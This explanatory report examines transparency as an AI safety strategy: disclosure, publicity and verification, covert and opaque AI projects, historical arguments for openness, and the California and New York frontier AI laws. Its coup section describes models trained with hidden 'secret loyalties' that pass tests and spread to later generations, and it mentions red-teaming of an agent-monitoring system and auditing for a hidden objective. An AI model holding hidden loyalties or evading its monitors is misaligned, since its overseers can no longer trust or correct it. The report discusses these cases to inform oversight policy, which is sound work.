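# Transparency as a safety strategy for AI: where it helps and where secret or state-run projects evade it

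## Transparency, disclosure and kinds of secret AI project

In AI debates, transparency means that people outside an AI developer can find out what it is doing. Many researchers and legislators want more of it from frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They hope that outsiders who can see the work will catch mistakes and restrain recklessness. The standard objection is that secret projects, especially government ones, will publish nothing, even if the rules require it of everyone else. People on both sides use "transparency", "disclosure" and "openness" loosely, so the argument is hard to follow without fixed definitions. It also helps to know how AI models are made, because some steps are much easier to hide than others.

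### How developers build a frontier model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To set the weights, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce each error. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power ("compute") and more human labour. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

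Chips are the best documented of these ingredients. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 15% of them, though it searched only for large facilities.

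A large data centre is also noticeable because of its power use and cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI compute, draw about 130 megawatts. A building that houses 10,000 of them has cooling equipment that looks out of place for its size, but 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside.

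The other ingredients leave very little visible evidence. From outside, a training run looks much like the same chips answering customers' questions. Weights are data, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same compute, are held in code and in people's heads. Good enough secrets can also let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, which leaves less to hide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

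### Five terms that people run together

Disclosure means that a developer gives specified information to the public, a regulator or another state. California, for example, requires developers covered by its law to send it confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use in-house (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). These summaries count as disclosure even if only a few officials read them.

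Publicity means disclosing conduct to everyone, so that any outsider can examine and criticise it. The usual example is the system card, a document in which a company describes a new model and the safety tests it ran. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model.

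Baume, in a study of how publicity and transparency relate, observes that writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Naurin (2017), in *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, uses "transparency" for information that is available and "publicity" for information that has reached people. The Council has released thousands of documents and regularly broadcasts its legislative deliberations, yet critics still call it one of the most secretive legislatures in the world. Naurin's sense of publicity is stricter than the one above, but his warning also applies to AI, because a system card restrains nobody if no competent person reads it.

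Transparency means that outsiders can find out what a developer is doing, through its own disclosure or by other means. In November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe what the two companies were building. Both hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, according to a summary of that reporting on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026). Outsiders learned this from people who talked to a reporter, not from a filing or system card. Developers also sometimes disclose many documents about matters that worried no one.

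Verification means that an outsider checks whether what a developer disclosed is true and complete. Without it, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Transformer, AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of outside checking. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests show whether safeguards perform as the developer believes. Checking completeness is usually harder, because the checker has to look for things that no document mentions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes, among many other measures, checking that data centres have no hidden rooms that could hold undeclared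 chips.

Openly releasing a model's weights means letting anyone download them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most developers keep back the training data and code, so "open-weight" is the accurate name. Open weights let researchers compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, which a system card cannot let them do. They reveal much less about how the developer trained the model, and nothing about what else the developer has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, but that is a long time in this field, and outsiders cannot download the strongest models.

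Open release also differs from other forms of transparency because it hands over the model itself, in the form of its weights, whereas a system card only provides information about the model. The recipients may include criminals or hostile armies, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Someone can therefore favour compulsory safety reports without favouring compulsory open weights, and many objections to openness apply only to the weights.

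### Who gets to see

The term "transparent" is incomplete without a specified audience, because the public, a regulator and a rival state want different things from a developer and can use what they get in different ways.

The public can criticise, boycott and vote, and it includes the independent experts most likely to spot a bad test. A regulator can compel answers and keep them confidential. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. One figure they propose disclosing is the share of a company's internal computation that goes to its most privileged in-house models, which outsiders could use to judge how quickly AI is taking over AI research. If publishing the figure might push competitors to speed up their own efforts, they would instead give it to officials or to auditors bound by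 confidentiality agreements. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call a similar arrangement "targeted transparency" in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

A rival state may not care how a chatbot responds to rude requests, but it will want to know how large an AI programme is, what it is for and whether the other side is keeping to any limits the two have agreed. It has little reason to trust a competitor's own account. Anything published for citizens also reaches the rival, while a confidential filing stays hidden from it for as long as the regulator can keep the secret. Sometimes a foreign intelligence service knows more about a programme than the taxpayers who fund it.

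### Four kinds of secrecy

The most familiar kind of secret AI project is a company's unreleased model. Stix and colleagues expect the world's most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that make them, and think some may never be used outside them. Internal deployment, the use of a model within the developer's own organisation, gives outsiders almost no information about the model. Kwon and Casper note that when a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. A model used only internally gets none of this scrutiny, and regulators cannot reliably determine that it exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

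Companies disclose some information when it suits them. IT之家 reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to work out an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders learned something about the model's abilities before they could use it. Commercial secrecy is also hard to maintain, because companies eventually want customers and their staff can resign and talk.

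A classified programme in a democracy is backed by law, and an employee who reveals its secrets may go to prison. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which imagines the United States bringing AI development into a single government project, quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI of general human ability. Some outsiders usually know about programmes of this sort. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a study of American state secrets, argues that the variety of people who know a secret matters as well as their number. If a few Justice Department lawyers are told of a plan that only intelligence officers knew about, they may object to it or raise their objection with other officials. An inspector general or a legislative committee could likewise ask difficult questions about an AI programme kept secret from the public,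 but only if someone has told them about it.

An authoritarian government can classify the same things, but it faces few or no independent courts, newspapers or opposition parties that could force disclosure. It can also often direct a nominally private company, which makes the company's secrets hard to distinguish from the state's. Outside scrutiny then comes mostly from foreigners, who depend on physical traces, trade records and informants. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million chips to China without assigning them to a particular company. This gap reflects missing records and is not evidence for or against a state project.

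Lastly, a developer can move to a jurisdiction that does not regulate AI. There it has no duty to disclose its work, and no official has the right to ask about it. It can therefore keep the work secret without classifying or disguising anything, even if its data centre is in plain view. Moving may also be getting easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that spread training over several data centres, which make a project less dependent on one enormous site.

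### Opaque programmes and covert projects

The distinction between opaque programmes and covert projects cuts across these four kinds and matters more for policy. Outsiders know that an opaque programme exists, but its owner keeps the contents secret. The owner of a covert project conceals its existence, or its true purpose or size. Pozen, building on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, draws nearly the same distinction between shallow and deep secrets. Photographs that an agency withholds are a shallow secret if citizens know it is withholding them, and a deep secret if citizens have no idea that any photographs exist.

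Outsiders know whom to ask about an opaque programme, but they lack access to it. A legislature can hold up the budget until it gets a briefing, and a rival government can propose inspections or plan around a cautious estimate. These efforts may fail, but outsiders can tell when they do.

Outsiders have to know about a covert project before they can subpoena it or bargain with it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no project exists, because a well-hidden project could produce the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they end up monitoring only the compute that its owners choose to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate checks and groups those for identifying covert projects separately from those for monitoring declared organisations and declared chips.

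Pozen insists that a secret's depth is a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. This view fits AI well, because a large project needs engineers, chip suppliers and an electricity company, each of whom knows a little. Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Everyone knows that governments spy, so spying in general is not a deep secret, though a particular operation may surprise everybody.

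### Three hard cases

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed in a routine risk report that it had an in-house system, "Model 2", which outperformed Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Had Anthropic left that out, its reports on Mythos 5 could still have been accurate, but they would have provided publicity about one model without transparency about the developer. An outsider who verified the reports would have found nothing wrong, since a report counts as complete if it covers whatever the firm had to report. Whether the stronger model counts as covert depends on how broadly one describes the secret. The research programme is merely opaque, because everybody assumes that frontier developers hold something back. A particular model is covert if outsiders have no idea it exists. One sentence acknowledging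 the model is enough to make it opaque instead, which is a fair argument for requiring that disclosure.

A government that announces an AI programme and publishes nothing more has disclosed only that the programme exists, which makes it opaque. Even that disclosure is useful, because journalists know there is a story, legislators know which budget line to ask about, and foreign analysts can start matching building sites and chip orders to a named programme. But an announcement can also mislead. If the government describes a modest research effort and builds one ten times larger, the project is covert under the definition because its true size is secret. The public may then be worse off than if it had heard nothing, because people have stopped wondering what the government is building.

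The last case is a data centre that its owner has registered for a false purpose. For example, the owner might declare that the chips serve an existing model to customers, but use them to train a new one. The project is covert because its purpose is secret, even though everyone can see the building. An undeclared facility is one that its owner has failed to report despite a rule requiring it. Here, by contrast, inspectors already have the address and know that there are AI chips inside. They need to check whether the declaration is true, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) suggests they could do this in part with a power meter.

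It would be worse if the owner registered the building as a cold store. The chips inside would then be an undeclared stockpile, and an inspector working through the list of data centres would have no reason to visit.

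## The argument for publicity and the objection from concealed projects

Inspectors cannot object to chips they know nothing about. Where people do look, advocates of publicity expect the scrutiny to change how developers behave, an idea that is about two centuries old.

### Bentham, Brandeis and Brin

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) is famous for the panopticon, a circular prison in which a warden hidden in a central tower could watch any inmate at any time. He also wanted the public to watch the warden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, a private operator would run the prison without public money and could be tempted to mistreat the inmates. Bentham would therefore let members of parliament and interested citizens walk in freely. If they found cruelty, the law and public opinion would punish the warden, so he would have a selfish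 reason to be humane.

In his later constitutional writings, Bentham applied the same device to governments. He called the citizens and newspapers who judge official conduct the "Public Opinion Tribunal". Its usual penalty was disgrace, but he thought it could also help citizens resist oppression, because the more of them know of an oppressive act, the more can refuse to obey. To supply the tribunal with facts, he wanted a public archive of government business, a legal right to consult it and a press free of censorship.

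Bentham, in *On Publicity*, called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy", but he did not want to expose everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity reports that he generally favoured the secret ballot, because an open vote could leave voters at the mercy of some powerful interest. According to the encyclopedia's article on Bentham, he never considered that a government could weaken the tribunal of public opinion by secretly limiting what it learns. The modern objection about concealed AI projects starts from this omission.

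"Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in a 1913 chapter of *Other People's Money*. The chapter was about the commissions that investment banks took for selling shares and bonds. The syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust, for example, had collected $62.5 million for a few weeks' work. Brandeis wanted bankers to print their fees in every circular and advertisement so that investors could refuse to pay them, but he did not want the law to cap the fees.

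Brandeis had little evidence that investors would refuse. In London that spring the public had bought only about 10% of nine issues worth $135.84 million, and the *Daily Mail* attributed this to resentment of the middlemen. But money was tight, and no disclosure rule had prompted the boycott. Brandeis is more persuasive on how disclosure fails. He wrote that an earlier British law against dishonest promoters had largely failed, partly because it only required them to file a statement with an official and partly because investors could waive their rights under it. He compared the filing requirement to letting a food manufacturer deposit its list of ingredients with a government department and leave the label blank.

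Bentham and Brandeis both envisioned the public watching a few powerful people. David Brin, an American physicist and novelist, thinks everyone should be able to watch everyone else, which he calls reciprocal accountability. *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, his reply to the security specialist Bruce Schneier, argues that markets, science and democracy all depend on participants who know enough to catch one another's mistakes. Schneier had objected that new information is most useful to people who already have power. Brin answered that powerful people can exploit their advantage most when secrecy is widespread, and that citizens can pool their influence through campaign groups and looser online networks. His later talk, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, adds that most error detection happens between equals and very little comes from the top.

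He illustrates the idea with a restaurant. In an open dining room, people who lean over to eavesdrop get caught, so most diners mind their own business. If the owner puts paper screens between the tables, the diners feel more private, but an eavesdropper can press an ear to the paper unnoticed.

### Hibbard's campaign and his exchange with Alexander

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, has argued since 2008 that AI developers should tell the public how their systems work and what they are for. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 petition he wrote with Baladis and other colleagues, called for transparent and open development of advanced AI. He mainly feared that AI would be used to manipulate people. Advertisers already paid for most of the internet, and he expected their successors to pay for AI companions that could slip persuasion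 into friendly conversation. Transparency would help because people can resist a system when they can see that it is trying to change their opinions.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made the case against openness three months earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He was responding to the launch of OpenAI, whose founders promised to share their work so that no single company or villain would control the technology. Alexander worried more about careless developers. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Because testing is slow, Dr. Good can win only with an advantage, and the hope is that the best researchers will understand the stakes and join the careful side. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on, so the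 most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

Alexander admits that this argument assumes AI might leap from modest to superhuman ability in a very short time, a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI would be difficult to control. He grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, sharing has a real benefit, since nobody can dominate the rest by owning the only powerful AI. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted the same reasoning in a message quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI.

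Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, rejected the idea of a hard takeoff. He argued that the first AI of human ability would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for an intelligence explosion. An AI also has to acquire knowledge by interacting with the world, which takes time.

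Hibbard argued from the same premises that a secret project would be hard to hide, because the system would use so many resources and have to interact with the world. He conceded that open source might help Dr. Amoral to start a secret project, but he thought that governments could detect such projects and stop them if overwhelming public opinion demanded it. He expected AI itself to be good at finding hidden AI. A year later, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) listed processors, network bandwidth, electricity and data gathering as the traces to look for. Governments already spend heavily on detecting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Hibbard wanted them to spend whatever it took to detect hidden AI.

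Hibbard was right that only a few institutions could afford a leading model. His point about data now looks weaker, because developers have trained their models largely on stored text, which a secret project can copy without drawing attention. His reply also relies on governments to find and stop secret AI. Alexander similarly expects the government to break up any company that grows too powerful, but neither explains who would stop a government.

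Hibbard asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. People who cannot see a developer's work cannot tell whether the developer is careful or merely claims to be. Under Alexander's argument, careful developers get a head start, but this requires some way to identify them.

Part of the disagreement came from treating transparency about AI and open-sourcing it as the same proposal. An unscrupulous developer could build a machine from published code, but not from a safety report. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in reply to Hibbard's *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a message to his mailing list. She supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. A post published by the Future of Life Institute made the general point that openness and secrecy vary along more than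 one dimension.

In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard proposed that any AI that communicates with the public online should lose its internet access unless its source code, design documents, training procedures and instructions are published. He rejected confidential audits because regulators too often end up serving the companies they regulate. Losing internet access would badly hurt a chatbot company, but it would not affect a system that designs weapons or trains other models in secret, since such a system never needs to communicate with the public.

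### The case for publicity in premises

Stripped of its history, the argument has five premises:

1. Dangerous conduct by a developer leaves facts that the developer can disclose.
2. A competent outsider receives those facts in time to act on them.
3. The outsider can impose a cost on the developer.
4. The developer wants to avoid that cost.
5. The rules cover every developer that matters.

If all five claims are true, developers will either avoid dangerous conduct or stop it when outsiders object. The claim about coverage may not hold for concealed projects. The other four can fail even for a famous company with customers, shareholders and a regulator, as Hibbard's favourite example shows.

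Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Hibbard drew a lesson about trade secrets, which let the company claim its software did one thing when it did another. He hoped people would one day be as angry about secret AI projects as Volkswagen owners were about their cars.

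Volkswagen's conduct left evidence in both the code and the exhaust, but the company did not give that evidence to any competent outsider. Its disclosures to regulators were false for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them around, and Volkswagen still blamed technical faults for more than a year. In this report's terms, verification provided the transparency that Volkswagen's disclosures had not. Publishing the source code might have helped, but measuring the exhaust was easier than reading a very large program and recognising what a few lines of it were for.

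Outsiders could punish Volkswagen once they knew about its emissions cheating. The company confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next year's models, and the affair eventually cost it more than €30 billion. Volkswagen plainly wanted to avoid such a loss, but fear of exposure can lead a company to hide its misconduct better instead of behaving well, as it did at Volkswagen.

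Let *B* be what a developer gains from dangerous conduct, *C* the loss that outsiders would impose on it if they found out, and *p* the probability that they find out in time. A purely self-interested developer holds back when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*. A disclosure duty is meant to raise *p*. Volkswagen faced an enormous *C* and went ahead, presumably because its managers thought *p* was tiny. If nobody checks the disclosures, the duty may hardly change *p* for a developer willing to lie, although it raises *C* by making the lie an offence.

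AI makes some of these quantities worse. A developer may believe that the first company to build superhuman AI will own much of the economy, or that slowing down would let a more reckless rival win. Either belief makes *B* huge. A model's dispositions are also much harder to measure than a car's exhaust. But a software company's staff talk to each other and to journalists, and a frontier developer needs outside investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers, who can all ask questions.

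### What happened when other industries had to disclose

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), describe how a successful disclosure rule works. An organisation releases information, and users who understand it change what they buy or whom they work for. The organisation notices and changes its conduct, and its next disclosure reflects the improvement. They call this an action cycle, and it stops if either the users or the organisation ignore the information.

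Restaurant grades come close to the ideal conditions. In 1998 Los Angeles County began having restaurants post a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used the different dates on which cities in the county adopted the rule to compare restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example of successful disclosure.

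Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that an unusual salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before grading began. When they accounted for it, the evidence that grading reduced illness disappeared. The improvement in scores remains, but a restaurant can raise its score without making its food much safer, and inspectors may mark more generously when the grade will be displayed. The same could easily happen with a published safety score for AI models.

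Hospital report cards had worse results. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. David Dranove and three colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Surgeons and hospitals had started to avoid the most seriously ill patients, whose deaths would raise the published rates. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but costs rose and outcomes for the sickest got worse. A developer that has to publish dangerous results may likewise run weaker tests, or test only the models it expects to pass.

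Company accounts are a slower and more encouraging case. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a 2023 essay about AI, Graham notes that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise financial reports and left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called them "a modest first installment". Investors found the reports useful, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on them, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. Graham expects AI disclosure to take years or decades to work for the same reasons. This is plausible but uncomfortable, because Congress could learn from crashes and improve the securities laws, but nobody would survive some of the AI accidents that people fear.

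Disclosure about AI also has a problem that restaurants and company accounts don't share, which is that most of the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are not the developer's customers. A diner who might get food poisoning can take their business elsewhere, but most of the people at risk from AI have no business to take away. Those who are customers may prefer the more capable model whatever its safety report says. Publicity about catastrophic risk therefore depends much more on legislators, regulators, insurers and employees than the usual talk of informed consumers suggests.

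### Coups and secret loyalties

Publicity is most promising as a defence against people who plan to use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace them. Advanced AI could also give a few executives or officials sole access to superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

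Their most disturbing case is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. A model with a secret loyalty would pass its tests and appear to obey the law until that person or group needed it. The head of an AI company might not need any human accomplices for such a plot, because he or she could order the company's AI workforce to train a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build the same loyalty into the generation after that, and the army would eventually buy robots that run on them.

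Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only in-house, and who is using them, for what purpose and with how much compute. They also want developers to publish the documents that describe how their models are supposed to behave, with redactions where necessary, and to explain their safeguards against a coup. Fuller versions of these disclosures would go to many employees, officials, independent experts and legislators from all the major parties. One of them would probably ask questions if one executive's account were using a tenth of the company's compute on work that nobody else could explain.

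Plotters are unusually vulnerable to questions of this kind because their plan would fail if it became known. Immanuel Kant held that any plan is unjust if its author could not announce it without defeating it, and gave the example of a large state that intends to absorb a small neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a police raid on the mafia would fail the same test. It prefers a revision by the philosopher David Luban, in which failing the test counts against a plan only if the resistance that would defeat it is morally justified. A coup fails even the revised test. A developer that skimps on safety testing, by contrast, can often announce what it is doing and carry on, so publicity changes its behaviour only if somebody else penalises it.

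The public can only question a model, which may not be enough to reveal a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marks and others trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that, like the public, could only question the model failed. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give auditors the model's internals, its training data, its code and the logs of how staff wrote the code. They would also split the work of building a model between teams so that no one person controlled every step.

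These measures have to be in place early. Once an executive has replaced most of the staff with AI, few people are left to notice anything or talk to a reporter, and the variety of people who know a secret, which Pozen considered very important, nearly disappears. If one project is far ahead of the others, outside auditors may not understand what they are examining, and the AI that helps them may be disloyal too. A powerful leader could also abolish the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but they think many people who would seize power if given the chance would not work hard to create that chance.

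Alexander wrote in 2015 that a company secretly using AI to take over the world was "sort of scary", but that he could not treat it as comparable to human extinction. Davidson and colleagues reply in effect that the new ruler might commit atrocities and, with AI to keep order, might never lose power. Readers who agree with Alexander will want less openness than readers who agree with Davidson and colleagues, even if both groups believe the same things about how AI works.

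### Doubts about transparency itself

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill raised the best-known doubt about transparency in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that transparency reduces secrecy, but that the main threat to trust is deception. People who know the public will read everything they write may become evasive or stop writing candidly. Meanwhile, readers receive more material than they can sort or check, and become more suspicious.

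The behaviour of officials offers some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that civil servants who know citizens can request their documents may move awkward discussions from paper to conversation. It also considers the odd suggestion that freedom of information works best when officials are barely aware of it. An AI company's lawyers could just as easily advise engineers not to write down their worries, leaving less for a regulator or a court to find.

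O'Neill wanted institutions to provide information that people could assess, and to face judgment from others with enough independence and expertise. This is close to what advocates of AI transparency mean by verification. She did not conclude that institutions should keep more secrets. Her criticism applies most strongly to a rule that requires many documents and no checking. A developer can partly address it by protecting employees who report problems, so that engineers can raise concerns frankly outside the official file.

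Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system enables people to understand and govern it. An algorithm works together with people, data and institutions, so its code may explain little about its effects. They add that transparency can do harm when it isn't backed by the power to act on what it reveals. If people see wrongdoing and nothing happens, they may become cynical, and the wrongdoers learn that they can survive exposure.

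Ananny and Crawford's point about understanding applies especially to AI models, because nobody can understand a model just by reading its weights. This is a strong reason to doubt that publishing everything will let citizens supervise AI. *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* admits that the amount of information would be enormous, but answers that any auditor would have to analyse it anyway and would do so more honestly in public. That addresses the worry about captured auditors, but it does not make the material easier to understand. A report of what a model did in a test, or of who is using it and why, is much easier to follow than the model itself. On the question of power, the argument for publicity already includes an outsider who can impose consequences. Ananny and Crawford show what happens when campaigners win disclosure but forget about that outsider.

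### The objection from concealed projects

So far the developers in question have had some duty to disclose, even if they lied. The objection concerns the rest:

1. Some AI projects lie beyond any disclosure duty.
2. They can stay hidden.
3. They can be large enough to be dangerous.
4. Disclosure by everyone else is therefore useless or harmful.

The claim that disclosure is useless needs different support from the claim that it is harmful. For disclosure to be useless, hidden projects would have to account for nearly all the danger. To use invented numbers, suppose that open developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and hidden projects, independently, have another 10%. The total risk is 19%. If publicity cuts the open developers' share to 2%, the total falls to about 12%, a large gain even though the policy doesn't affect the hidden projects. If the hidden projects instead have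 a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same improvement only lowers the total from 91% to about 90%. People who find the objection obvious are usually assuming something like this second case.

Disclosure is harmful only if it makes hidden projects more dangerous or makes open developers less able to compete with them or guard against them. Alexander described the first possibility when he had Dr. Amoral download Dr. Good's plans. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies it to a real company, arguing that OpenAI's shared results made it easier to create rivals, some of whom might care less about safety, and that unknown groups could use those results too. Disclosure duties could also require an open developer to spend time and money that a hidden one saves. In Brin's restaurant, the concealed project would be the snoop behind the paper screen, who hears the other tables but cannot be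 heard. Reciprocal accountability was supposed to prevent that, but it works only if everyone can observe everyone else.

The objection depends less on projects staying hidden than its usual wording suggests. A state programme that is known to exist but opaque can also escape every disclosure duty, because the only people who know enough to complain work for the state. Hibbard's claim that large projects are hard to hide addresses covert projects, but it doesn't solve the problem that nobody can stop an opaque project run by a powerful government.

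In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, Brin also warns that nothing is more likely to drive talented researchers to secret labs in the Himalayas, Siberia or the Gobi than a suspension of research that they resent. His precedent is Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom McCarthy-era suspicion drove from the United States to China, where he helped to build Mao's missiles. Brin gives no evidence that the labs exist, and his warning is about a moratorium, not disclosure. Researchers whose employers have to publish safety tests can go on doing research, so they should have much less reason to leave. Qian was also treated more harshly than engineers would be under any disclosure law, since the American government had taken away his security clearance and restricted his movements for five years.

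## What disclosure rules reveal about AI companies and what they miss

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have disclosure laws for frontier developers. Disclosure should work best on the companies these laws cover, because they have customers, staff who talk and regulators with authority over them. If it cannot restrain OpenAI or Google, it is unlikely to restrain a secret or state-run laboratory. Yet much of what the public learned in 2026 about AI agents breaking into other people's computers came from a developer that had no clear legal duty to publish it, while the incident reports that the laws require go to officials in confidence.

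### What the laws require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate the largest models, and then convened experts to advise on a replacement. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations, and Newsom signed it into law in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called the bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

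The law covers any developer that trains a "frontier model", which the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and publish a short notice, including their web address, with each model they release. The fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue is unlikely to face them.

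A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and when it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

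With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. Both releases would probably break the law now if the models were above the threshold.

Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each company sends it a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The company must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts all these reports from its public records law. Starting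 in January 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents without the companies' names. Customers won't be able to tell from it which companies to avoid, so the summary cannot start the action cycle that disclosure is supposed to set off.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also creates a dedicated office,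 funded by large developers, that can add reporting requirements. That power could matter more than the shorter deadline. California's emergency office lacks it, so legislators there have to amend the law whenever a new sort of accident appears.

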